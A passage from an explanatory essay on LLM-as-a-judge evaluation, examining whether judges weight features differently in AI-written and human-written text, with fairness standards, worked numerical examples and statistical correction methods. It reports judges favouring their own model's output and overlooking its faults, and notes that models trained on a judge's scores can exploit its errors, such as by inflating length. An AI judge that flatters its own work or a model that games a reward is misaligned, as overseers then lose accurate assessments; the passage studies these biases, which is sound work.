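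If judges do reward predictability, it could make a single rule look like two, as clarity did in the earlier example. Suppose a judge gives 0.5 points for each point of originality and 0.4 for each point of predictability, in all texts. In human texts, one more point of originality lowers predictability by 0.5, because people who have unusual ideas also use unusual words. In AI texts it lowers predictability by only 0.1. If researchers measure originality but not predictability, the apparent weights of originality are

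human texts: 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.30

AI texts: 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46

The judge would seem to give original ideas more credit when a model wrote them. No published study seems to have tested this on AI and human texts. Tutone and colleagues came closest by comparing story scores with predictability, but the judge's scores for AI stories were too close to the maximum to be informative. Wataoka and colleagues compared the effect of predictability on a judge's scores for its own text and for other models' text, but not for human text.

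### What the table leaves out

The writer-by-judge table can show whether judges choose AI text more often than people do, and whether they choose their own model's text more often still. It can't show the judges' weights, because each cell contains a single average, and different weights can produce the same average.

To find such a difference, researchers would have to go back to the individual texts, measure their features and add two terms:

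score = mean + writer effect + judge effect + own-text premium + b × feature + d × (feature × own text)

Here *d* is how much more or less the feature counts in the judge's own text than in other models' text. Spiliopoulou and colleagues' model could include such a term for the human score, but it uses a single *b* per judge for all texts. It therefore treats self-preference as a fixed bonus.

Pombal and colleagues tested whether self-preference varied with properties of the criteria, but not with properties of the texts. On medical answers, judges were especially likely to overlook faults in their own output when a criterion described something the answer should not do, or concerned communication or emergency referrals. The criterion's length made no such difference. Self-preference therefore depends on what the judge is checking, but the study doesn't show whether a feature such as detail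 counts differently in the judge's own text.

Even a clear *d* in this formula would concern a judge's own text and other models' text. Comparing AI with human text requires human writers in the table too, with scores for their texts. When the judge makes choices instead, as in Laurito and colleagues' experiments, researchers can give the two texts in each pair separate weights:

log-odds of choosing the AI text = c + w₁ × (feature of the AI text) − w₂ × (feature of the human text)

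If the judge applies the same criteria to both, w₁ and w₂ will be equal. Laurito and colleagues' data are public, so someone could try this, but the product data are poorly suited to it because the AI descriptions used features taken from the human ones. If both texts in a pair always mention the same number of selling points, the regression can't separate the effect of one text's selling points from the effect of the other's. The film summaries may vary more independently, but only 250 of them are human-written, and having five models write about each film doesn't increase that number.

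## When different criteria are fair

Suppose a careful study finds that a judge gives polish a weight of 0.6 in human texts and 0.1 in AI texts. This could be unfair or sensible, depending on what the score is for. Fairness is owed to the people with a stake in the score rather than to the text itself. They include a student whose essay competes with AI essays, an applicant who used a model to write a cover letter, and a reader who wants to know which of two answers to trust.

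### The argument for equal weights

The case against different weights runs as follows:

1. The rubric lists everything that should count.
2. Origin is not on the list.
3. Texts that are equal in everything that should count deserve equal scores.
4. Therefore each feature must have the same weight, whoever wrote the text.

Test designers reason similarly. AERA, APA and NCME, three American associations for education research, psychology and educational measurement, jointly publish *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. It uses "construct" for the quality a test aims to measure, and "construct-irrelevant variance" for differences in scores that come from anything else. For example, handwriting is irrelevant when a rater judges the content of an essay. The Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* gives the example of a maths test whose language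 demands unfairly hinder some students. On this view, whether a human or an AI wrote a text is also irrelevant when a judge rates its content.

The first premise is rarely true. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), judges rate "quality of writing" from 0 to 10. The prompt lists no criteria, so each judge has to supply its own. Detailed rubrics also reflect their writers' choices. Park and Han's rubric gave half of its 100 points to expression, compared with 10 of 45 in the Korean national framework it drew on. The raters helped write it after learning which essays in an earlier batch students had written and which models had written. Such a rubric could favour one group without mentioning origin, although in this study the LLM essays also scored higher under other weightings.

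The second premise is usually true, but a rubric may include a criterion that depends on whether a person or a model wrote the text. For example, if a teacher wants to grade what a student has learned, an essay written by a model is almost no evidence of that, however good it is.

The third premise depends on what "equal" means. If it means identical in wording, every blind judge complies automatically. If it means equally good, the two texts may have quite different features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that people on opposite sides of fairness disputes can all appeal to the principle of treating like cases alike, because it doesn't settle which similarities matter.

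The conclusion does follow when the rubric's criteria are features of the text. If a rubric takes off 0.2 points for each spelling error, the judge only has to count the errors, and no fact about the author changes the count. It doesn't follow when the judge has to estimate something the text doesn't show directly.

### When a feature is only evidence

A judge has to infer whether a claim is true, or how much effort or learning went into an essay, from features of the text, and a feature can be better evidence in one group than in another. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an example from criminal justice. Women are usually less likely than men with similar criminal records to commit violent crimes later, so a risk score that ignores gender can overestimate women's risk. Wisconsin, among others, has therefore adopted gender-specific scores.

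Polish could work like this in writing. People who revise their sentences often revise their arguments too, whereas a model can produce polished prose around a weak argument. Suppose experts rate the quality of the arguments in many texts, and their ratings follow these averages:

human texts: quality = 2 + 0.6 × polish

AI texts: quality = 5 + 0.1 × polish

A judge that can't assess the arguments uses one formula for every text:

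score = 3 + 0.4 × polish

| Polish | Average quality, human texts | Average quality, AI texts | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

The judge scores rough human texts 0.6 points too high and polished ones 0.6 points too low. It scores rough AI texts 1.4 points too low and polished ones 0.4 points too high. A judge that used both of the experts' formulas would make none of these errors on average.

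This is the strongest reply to the argument for equal weights, but it has limits. If the rubric asks for polish itself, two texts with a polish of 8 have earned the same score, and the experts' views on the arguments are irrelevant. The reply also fails once the judge can assess the arguments properly, because polish and origin then add no information about them. And the 0.1 is specific to particular models and prompts, so it may not hold for next year's models.

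People sometimes have good reason to ignore a real difference. Airport security screens everyone's bags, although some passengers pose less risk than others. The organizers of a writing competition might likewise want one rule for every entry, even if that makes the judging somewhat less accurate.

### Four standards and how they conflict

Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness for tests and algorithms. Four of them matter most here:

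- Same features, same score: two texts with the same measured features get the same score.
- Same quality, same score: equally good texts get the same score on average, whoever wrote them.
- Same score, same quality: texts with a given score are equally good on average in both groups. For probability estimates, researchers call a version of this calibration.
- No effect of origin alone: a text's score stays the same when only its origin changes.

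The third standard comes from research on college admissions. *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966; journal version 1968) called a test biased against or in favour of a group if its predictions for that group were consistently too low or too high. Cleary used the SAT, an admissions test, to predict the grades of Black and white students at three colleges. At two colleges, the same line fitted both groups. At the third, the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. By Cleary's definition, the one-formula judge in the polish example is biased, because texts that score 6.2 have an average quality of 6.8 if human-written and 5.8 if AI-written.

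Cleary's test can also flag a score that is merely imprecise. *A Note on Minority Group Test Bias Studies* (Reilly, 1973) showed that, under certain conditions, even a second version of the exam being predicted would give two parallel lines at different heights. The same thing happens in the earlier example of noisy expert ratings, where essays rated 6 had a true quality of 5.8 or 6.2 depending on origin. Parallel lines indicate a difference in level, not weight, so this kind of error can't explain the gap between 0.6 and 0.1.

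Applying the second standard to the polish example requires a few more assumptions. Suppose polish averages 5 in human texts and 8 in AI texts, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. Suppose also that quality varies around each group's line with a standard deviation of 1.2, and that all the distributions are bell-shaped. The table compares the one-formula judge with a judge that uses the experts' two formulas. Each cell gives the figure for human texts, then for AI texts.

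| | One formula | Two formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a text with a polish of 8 | 6.2, 6.2 | 6.8, 5.8 |
| Average quality of texts that score 5.8 | 6.2, 5.7 | 5.8, 5.8 |
| Average score of texts with a quality of 8 | 6.0, 6.3 | 6.5, 5.8 |
| Average score of texts with a quality of 4 | 4.7, 6.2 | 4.5, 5.8 |

The one-formula judge gives texts with the same features the same score, and the two-formula judge's scores mean the same quality in both groups. But neither judge reliably gives equally good texts the same score. The two-formula judge gives almost every AI text about 5.8, whether it is excellent or terrible, because polish is such a weak sign of how good its argument is. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn of the same problem in lending. A bank that looks only at an applicant's neighbourhood can estimate risk accurately on average and still refuse loans to creditworthy people in risky areas.

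The two-formula judge could be changed to meet the second standard, but if it kept its formula for human texts, it would have to give polish a weight of 7.25 in AI texts. That is the opposite of what the evidence supports, and it would put many scores outside the scale.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a conflict of this kind is almost unavoidable for yes-or-no qualities. Suppose a judge estimates the probability that an essay's main claim is true, and the claim is true in 60% of human essays and 30% of AI essays. Suppose also that the judge meets the second standard, averaging 0.8 for essays with true claims and 0.3 for the others in both groups. Its average estimates are then

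human essays: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

AI essays: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45

The first matches the share of true claims, but the second is 15 points too high, so the estimates don't mean the same thing in both groups. Changing the 0.8 and 0.3 can't fix both groups at once unless the judge is always right or the groups have equal shares of true claims. The theorem applies to human decision-makers as well as algorithms. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) found that a calibrated system can equalise one type of error between groups, but does no better than an existing system with some of its predictions randomised.

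*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) describes a similar result for continuous scores, which Darlington published in 1971. Suppose origin has a correlation of 0.2 with quality, and the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality. Cleary's standard then requires scores to correlate with origin at 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, while equal scores for equal quality require 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Both figures approach 0.2 as the judge becomes more accurate, so a better judge reduces the conflict between the two standards. Adjusting a poor judge's weights only trades a violation of one standard for a violation of the other.

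The fourth standard depends on what else changes with origin. If every word stays the same, a judge that sees only the text always passes, even if it weights polish differently in texts that look AI-written, but a judge that also sees a label may fail. *Same Text, Different Filename* gives judges identical documents under filenames that suggest different authors. In a pilot with one model, scores were 0.24 points lower when the filename contained an LLM's name than when it contained a human's. The prompt was only about the quality of the writing, so the name was irrelevant and the penalty was unfair by any of the four standards.

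*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) also lets everything that group membership causes change. In its example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars and ignores race overcharges members of that race, but an insurer that considers race can correct for this. Similarly, if a model's text has three more points of polish than a person's when their arguments are equally good, a fair judge of arguments would subtract three points of polish from AI texts. This adjusts the level of polish but not the weight the judge gives it. Deciding what to hold fixed is difficult because almost everything in a text depends on who wrote it.

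Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that calibration is the only common statistical standard that fairness might require. A plainly fair algorithm that predicts coin flips from each coin's known bias can violate all the others. Critics reply that scores may mean the same thing for one pair of groups but not for others. For example, a judge could be calibrated for human and AI texts overall but underrate students who write in a second language.

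According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, test researchers argued about such definitions for a decade and never agreed on one, partly because the definitions express different values. The purpose of the score is a better guide to which standard to use. A score that reports a property of the text should follow the first standard, because a reader deciding how far to trust an answer needs a given score to mean the same quality in both groups. The second standard suits a prize competition, where a good writer has most reason to complain if someone else's equally good work gets a higher score.

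### Hard cases

Suppose a student and a model each cite an article that doesn't exist. If the rubric asks for accurate references, both should lose the same number of points, because readers can't find either article. But suppose the judge has checked only that reference, and past checks show that when a text has one fake reference, 40% of the others are also fake if a model wrote it, compared with 10% if a student did. The judge then has reason to give the model's text a lower score for overall accuracy, unless it checks every reference. The student may also have broken a rule against inventing sources, but the school can deal with that separately from the quality of the text.

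Equal weights wouldn't help if the judge rewarded both fake citations. *BiasScope* (2026) calls this kind of mistake authority bias, in which a judge relies too much on cited literature or phrases such as "studies show" and overlooks whether the content is accurate.

When a judge seems to treat length differently in human and AI text, the cause is often a difference in task. Twelve hundred words may be right for an essay, but they are too many for a chatbot's answer about which platform a train leaves from. A 1,200-word answer from a person at a help desk should lose just as many points. As with the mismatched prompts discussed earlier, a study that compared human essays with chatbot answers would make a sensible judge seem to reward length only in human texts. Length can also be evidence of effort, since 500 extra words may take a student an hour and a model a few seconds. A teacher who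 grades effort can reasonably count length for the student alone, but that reason doesn't apply when the rubric is about the quality of the answer.

Suppose a story contains the phrase "the kitchen was loud with nobody". Readers may disagree about whether it is an error or a deliberate image. If the score measures the story's effect on readers who don't know the author, the phrase should count the same whoever wrote it. If the score measures the writer's control of language, intention matters, and the story's origin may be weak evidence of intention. The rest of the story is usually better evidence. For example, if similar phrases appear whenever a character is grieving, they are probably deliberate. A judge that treats the phrase as an error because the author seems to be a student learning English could be wrong about that student, who has little chance to prove the phrase was deliberate.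 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem, which the philosopher Grant calls evidentiary unfairness. People in disadvantaged groups often have fewer of the features that predict success, so those who would succeed have trouble showing it.

Neither of the judge's two formulas works for texts that a person drafts and a model polishes. Suppose a draft has a polish of 4, so its expected quality is 4.4, and a model raises its polish to 8. The human formula gives the new version 6.8 and the AI formula gives it 5.8, although the argument hasn't changed. Polish is no longer evidence of the writer's care. If many people polish their drafts this way, the human formula's weight of 0.6 on polish will become too high even for texts that people drafted themselves. A judge that assesses the argument directly avoids this problem and doesn't need to decide who the author is.

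### Can human ratings be the standard?

Every standard except the first and the last needs a measure of quality, which usually comes from people. But people, like LLM judges, may use different criteria for human and AI texts. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, from the large testing organisation ETS, covers both human raters and automated systems.

In *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor* (2025), 60 people and 60 AI assessors (30 each from ChatGPT and Kimi) rated 16 stories. People rated the human stories as more original than the AI ones, while the AI assessors showed no preference. The AI assessors rated the AI stories as more appropriate, while people showed no preference. The AI assessors look biased about appropriateness if people's ratings are the reference, and people look biased about originality if the AI ratings are. These results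 can't show which group is right, and 16 stories are too few to generalise from. Assessors also rated stories from their own culture as more appropriate, so the reference depends on which people do the rating.

Biased ratings can make an unfair judge look accurate. Suppose the true weight of polish in AI texts is 0.3, but experts who recognise AI writing mark down the most polished texts, so the weight in their ratings is only 0.1. A judge that used 0.1 would match the experts and repeat their bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias. For example, if police arrest one group more often for the same offence, an algorithm that predicts arrests will overstate that group's risk. They note that researchers often switch to a less biased outcome, such as arrests for violent crime. For texts, less biased outcomes include whether a program runs, whether the references exist, and whether a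 student can explain the essay's argument in person.

Some texts also have more than one reasonable rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied 11 rating tasks and eight LLMs. Judges selected by the usual methods, with human raters having to pick a single answer for each item, performed up to 30% worse than judges selected when raters could mark every answer they found reasonable. An expert who calls the phrase about the kitchen an error and a judge that calls it a choice may both be reasonable. If ambiguous phrases are more common in human stories, requiring one answer could make a judge look less accurate on human stories than on AI ones.

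Human ratings are still the right reference for some questions. If the score is meant to predict how much readers will enjoy a story, the raters' own enjoyment is the right thing to measure, at least for readers like them. Ratings are only evidence of whether a claim is true, and checking the claim is better. For qualities between these two cases, such as originality, human ratings are usable if the raters followed the blind procedure described earlier and used the same rubric as the judge. The result should also hold for a second group of raters with a different background.

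### Stated and hidden differences

If a judge weighs criteria differently for AI-written and human-written text, its operators could say so in the rubric. Writers could then object to the rule, and outsiders could test whether the judge follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that fairness may require an explanation of how an algorithm reached its result. An undisclosed difference is hard to challenge, particularly since judges' explanations often leave out what influenced the score.

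However, a rule can be stated openly and still be arbitrary, such as one that deducts twice as many points for spelling errors in AI texts. A stated rule also gives people a reason to disguise who wrote a text. If polish earned fewer points in AI texts, people might add typos to them. The judge would also have to decide who wrote each text, and it would sometimes apply the rule for AI texts to human writing. In the tests described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged about one human text in a thousand. At that rate, a judge grading two million student-written exam essays would apply the wrong rule to about 2,000 of them.

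A rule about the evidence is usually better than a rule about who wrote the text. "Check the claims, and don't treat fluent prose as a sign that they are true" applies to every text. If the judge follows it, polish stops affecting the score for accuracy, and the judge can score a text without identifying its writer. Operators would have to test whether the judge follows the rule, since judges often fail to follow changes in their criteria. A rule about origin makes more sense when the score is for the writer's own work, as in "passages written by a model earn no credit for learning". Even then, the school needs reliable evidence of who wrote the passage. Park and Han reject using their scores or the patterns they found to accuse individual students.

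### When a difference in weight is bias

A difference in weight may disappear after researchers account for ceilings, missing features and measurement error. If it remains, it counts as bias when at least one of these conditions holds:

- The rubric asks for something that the text shows in full, such as correct spelling, and the judge counts it differently depending on origin.
- The feature is irrelevant to what the rubric asks for, but affects the score more in one group.
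- The judge has already checked the quality directly, but still uses the feature and origin to guess at it.
- The purpose of the assessment requires one rule for everyone, as in a competition that promises it.
- The judge is estimating a hidden quality, and the difference in its weights is larger than the evidence supports or goes in the opposite direction.

For the last condition, researchers can compare the judge's difference in weight with the one in a trustworthy reference:

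excess = (judge's AI weight − judge's human weight) − (reference AI weight − reference human weight)

If the experts' ratings in the polish example are trustworthy, the reference difference is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. A judge that gives polish a weight of 0.6 in human texts and 0.1 in AI texts has an excess of zero. A judge with weights of 0.6 and −0.2 has an excess of −0.3, so it discounts polish in AI texts too much. The judge that uses 0.4 for every text has an excess of +0.5. If its scores are meant to estimate the quality of the argument, they favour polished AI texts over equally polished human ones.

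## Using AI raters on AI-written content

How much harm a judge's bias does depends on which texts compete with each other. Suppose a judge scores human texts accurately but makes two errors on AI texts. It adds a bonus of 0.5 points to each one, and it gives 0.2 points too many for every hundred words. Here is how it would score three texts of known quality:

| Text | Quality | Score with the bonus only | Score with both errors |
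|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 300 words | 7.0 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Model B, 600 words | 6.6 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| Person, 300 words | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

The bonus doesn't affect the order of the two models, because both get it. The length error puts the weaker model first. The person's text is the best of the three, but it comes second with the bonus alone and last with both errors.

### What goes wrong in each use

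When developers rank AI systems against each other, a general preference for AI text cancels out, as the bonus does here. The ranking can still be biased if the judge gives the wrong weight to a feature that differs between the systems, or if the judge's own model is competing and the judge favors it.

In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), people submitted their own data and questions and chose between two models' complete analyses, without knowing which models had produced them. Three LLM judges then chose between the analyses in 500 of these pairs. People chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for the judges. The judges chose the analysis that had involved more tool calls, such as running code, 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.6% for people. The judges' rankings of the 12 models correlated with people's ranking at only 0.46 to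 0.64.

Some of that disagreement may be noise. Each pair had only one human vote, so we can't tell how often two people would have agreed, and each model appeared only about 83 times in the sample. Human votes also aren't always the better reference. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these pairs, while people chose it in 40.5%. Human votes are the better guide for a company that wants satisfied users, but perhaps not for one that needs sound statistics.

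Both the bonus and the wrong weight distort studies that compare AI with people. In an extreme case, the judge ranked human literature reviews last, although experts ranked them first. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found a similar problem in search, where LLM judges significantly favoured systems that use an LLM to order the results. An LLM judge's scores are therefore not enough to show that an AI system beats people or an older kind of software.

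When an LLM judges a mix of AI-written and human-written texts, such as job applications or conference papers, authors who use AI may gain at the expense of those who don't, as the peer-review simulation described earlier suggests. If the number of places is fixed, each author who gets a place because of their text's style takes it from another author. Authors can also respond by having a model polish their work, which leaves fewer unpolished texts for comparison and makes the judge's preference harder to notice.

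When a model is trained on a judge's scores, all the answers come from that model, so a flat bonus for AI text cancels out and only the weights the judge gives to features of AI text matter. Judging human text well doesn't protect against errors in those weights. Training also magnifies a small error, because the model can change the feature a lot. If training on the example judge's scores led a model to write 900 words instead of 300, the error in the length weight alone would add 1.2 points.

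Judges and reward models do have such errors. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 were highly susceptible to several. Neither this result nor those above show how much a model picks up in training from a judge that weights features differently in AI text.

### Why agreement on human texts doesn't carry over

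If a judge agrees with experts on human essays, the features it rewards correlate with quality in those essays, but they may not in AI essays, as with the GRE scoring engine described earlier.

A judge that agrees with people on older AI texts may also fail to agree with them on newer ones. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes an LLM judge for short stories that combined five configurations of models and prompts, chosen for their agreement with people on 97 older stories, some by Reddit users and some by models from 2023. The judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.644, though this is probably optimistic because the same stories were used to choose and test the configurations.

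The researchers then gave the judge 60 pairs of new stories. Each pair had one story by a model trained to reason at length (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and one by a model without that training (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). The judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while seven human readers gave the reasoning models' stories 55.2% of their votes. In the DeepSeek pairs, the judge chose the reasoning model's story 95% of the time, and the readers chose it 42.9% of the time.

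The readers hardly agreed with each other, so their votes don't establish which stories were better, but they do show that readers didn't share the judge's near-unanimous preference. Sentence length may explain part of that preference, since the judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, particularly for engagement (a correlation of −0.70 between sentence length and score).

Testing a judge on human and AI texts together doesn't solve the problem. Suppose experts and a judge score eight texts:

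| | Human texts | AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' scores | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| Judge's scores | 2, 4, 3, 5 | 8, 9, 9, 8 |
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Across all eight texts, the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' is 0.91, but the judge gives the best and worst AI texts the same score. The pooled correlation is high because both the judge and the experts score the AI texts higher as a group. The narrow-range problem described earlier doesn't explain the tied scores, since the experts' scores are equally spread out in both groups.

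Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, found a similar pattern in 300 submissions to the ICLR 2026 conference. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. But none distinguished the accepted papers chosen for a talk from those chosen only for a poster, whereas human ratings did (medians of 6.5 and 5.33). The human ratings had an advantage because they informed the decisions. Still, if a judge can't separate good papers from excellent ones, a small bonus for style may determine which papers it ranks highest.

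Percentage agreement can mislead in another way. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), who tested 21 judges in about 541,000 judgments, warn that it doesn't correct for chance. Suppose people find 90% of AI answers acceptable but only 50% of human ones. A judge that accepts everything then agrees with people on 90% of the AI answers and 50% of the human ones, so it seems to be a much better judge of AI text. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

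kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is zero for this judge in both groups. Validation should therefore report kappa or a correlation separately for human and AI texts.

### Correcting averages with human ratings

If a judge is biased but still informative, a small sample of human ratings can correct its averages. The method is called prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives this version:

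corrected average = judge's average − average of (judge's score − human rating) in the rated sample

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the result is unbiased at any sample size for yes-or-no verdicts, and the same formula works for scores. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 human essays and 1,000 AI essays, plus a separate random sample of 100 of each kind that people also rate.

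| | Judge's average | Average error in the rated sample | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human essays | 6.0 | +0.1 | 5.9 |
| AI essays | 7.0 | +0.6 | 6.4 |

The correction halves the gap, from 1.0 to 0.5. If the researchers had pooled the two samples, they would have subtracted the same 0.35 from both averages and left the gap at 1.0, so they need a separate estimate of the judge's error for each group.

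The uncertainty comes from both the large set and the rated sample:

standard error = √(variance of judge's scores ÷ number of essays + variance of errors ÷ number of rated essays)

If the standard deviation is 1.2 for the judge's scores and 1.0 for its errors, the standard error is √(1.44/1000 + 1/100) = 0.11 for each group and 0.15 for the gap. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. Ignoring the uncertainty in the correction would give an interval from 0.4 to 0.6, which is far too narrow. Scoring thousands more essays with the judge would barely reduce the uncertainty, because nearly all of it comes from the 100 ratings per group.

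The judge's scores are useful here only if its errors vary less than the human ratings do. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the correction helps about as much as doubling the number of human ratings. But if the judge's scores are unrelated to quality in AI essays, its errors vary more than the ratings, and the researchers would do better to average the 100 human ratings alone. A refinement called PPI++ reduces the judge's influence in such cases.

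For yes-or-no verdicts there is an older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true share = (share the judge accepts + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. These rates can differ between human and AI answers, so they need to be measured separately for each group. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both groups, but a specificity of 0.8 for human answers and 0.5 for AI answers. If 60% of the human answers and 50% of the AI answers are correct, the judge accepts 62% of the human answers and 70% of the AI answers. Correcting both figures with the rates for human answers gives 60% and 71%, which puts the AI 11 points ahead when it is actually 10 points behind. Correcting each figure with its own group's rates gives the true 60% and 50%.

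Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data, even though models had written all the answers. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, the denominator in the formula was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. A value of zero would mean the judge was guessing. On these questions, one comparison used the same rates for both models and ranked the wrong model ahead with high confidence. "AI text" may therefore be too broad a group for calibration, and studies that compare models should estimate the judge's error separately for each one. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) made separate estimates for each combination of task, model and setup when correcting the errors of an automatic answer parser.

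The rated sample also has to represent the texts in question. If raters took only short AI essays to save time, they would miss an error that grows with length. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for unrepresentative samples. It combines a model that predicts human ratings with weights that make the sample resemble the target texts, and it gives valid estimates if either part is good enough. Neither part can make up for having no ratings of one kind of text.

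### Why the ranking of single texts stays wrong

Subtracting 0.6 from every AI essay's score leaves the AI essays in the same order. In the eight-text example, the best and worst AI texts would still tie. If a judge overrates long AI essays by a point and underrates short ones by a point, its average error may be zero, so there would be nothing to subtract.

The correction also requires knowing who wrote each text. Researchers who build a benchmark know this, but a teacher grading essays usually doesn't.

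In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) measure how much changes such as reformatting move a judge's scores. They then move the scores closer together and add random noise, so that such changes will rarely shift the results by more than a chosen amount. The new scores had correlations of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. This method stops a benchmark from presenting small differences as certain, but adding noise doesn't show which text deserved a higher score. A high correlation with the original rankings also isn't evidence of accuracy if those rankings were biased.

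### What the common remedies fix

Hiding authorship labels from the judge removes their effect on scores and takes almost no effort, so it is a sensible default. But the judge may still detect AI prose from the text itself, or give higher scores to features typical of it.

Telling the judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text brings back the label effect, which *The Silent Judge* also found in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge could in principle use this information to make a justified adjustment, such as treating polish in AI-written text as weaker evidence of a good argument. But an operator who wants that adjustment would do better to estimate it from human ratings and apply it to the judge's scores afterward.

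Stricter rubrics are meant to keep judges from filling in vague criteria with their own. But *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found that many judges' overall verdicts don't follow from their scores on the rubric's criteria. Long rubrics can also make judges more lenient. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chatbot that encouraged a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the answer broke a rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given a long set of rules that included it. Every model they tested became more inconsistent as the set of rules grew.

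Both problems are reasons to score one criterion per call and combine the scores with a published formula. The formula sets how much each criterion counts in the total, but fluent prose can still raise the score for originality.

Panels of different models reduce errors that the members don't share. The average of *k* equally accurate judges whose errors have a correlation *r* is as precise as the average of

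k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8. Even this is too optimistic when the judges share a taste. If each of the ten overrates AI texts by 0.6 points, so does their average, however many judges join. The five models that preferred AI product descriptions would make a panel of this kind. So would the five configurations of the story judge, each of which favoured the reasoning models' stories in 87% to 99% of the comparisons that it didn't score as ties.

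Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This keeps several similar models from outvoting a different one, but no set of weights can remove a bias that every judge shares. Human ratings can remove such a bias. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, reports that a regression calibrated on five human-labelled datasets had half the maximum error of the best 14-model panel.

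Having one model check another's reasoning is no more dependable. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Models* with nine models and four biases. GPT-4o was the best checker for three biases and GLM-5 for the fourth. A model that resisted a bias well on its own could still be a poor checker. They did not test a preference for AI text, so the best checker for that bias is unknown.

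Style control estimates how much features such as length and formatting affect a judge's scores and removes that effect. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared five judges and found that style affected them far more than the order of the answers did, mostly because they preferred formatted text to plain prose. The right correction differs between judges, because Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. Applying the same length penalty to every judge would make Claude's bias worse.

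The correction may also need to differ between human and AI texts. Suppose length deserves no credit, but a judge gives it a weight of 0.1 in human texts and 0.3 in AI texts. Subtracting the average effect of 0.2 from both leaves weights of −0.1 and +0.1, so the judge penalizes long human texts and still rewards long AI ones. Some features that judges favour are partly matters of substance. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* found that LLM judges put more emphasis than people do on concreteness and empathy, and on detail in academic advice. Removing the effect of detail altogether would penalize answers that are better because they are more specific.

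### Current guidance on auditing judges

The preprint *Auditing the Judge*, by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, describes a way to find which features need correcting. The team first looks for features that might explain why a judge and people disagree in some cases. It then takes cases where the judge and people agree, edits one feature and checks whether the judge changes its choice. Finally, it uses a regression to remove the estimated effect of each feature without retraining the judge.

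EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* gives figures from the November 2026 version, which used 1,830 disagreements. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed the judges' choices in 28.6% of cases on average. Using a professional tone reversed them in 15.4%, and adding technical jargon in 8.3%. The regression corrected about 31.8% of the shifts caused by bias. These reversal rates don't separate AI-written answers from human-written ones. Applying the same edits to both kinds would turn the audit into the crossed test described earlier.

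Google published guidance in October 2026 on auditing LLM judges. As Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it has three parts:

- Stability: score the same output several times. Large swings suggest that the rubric is too ambiguous.
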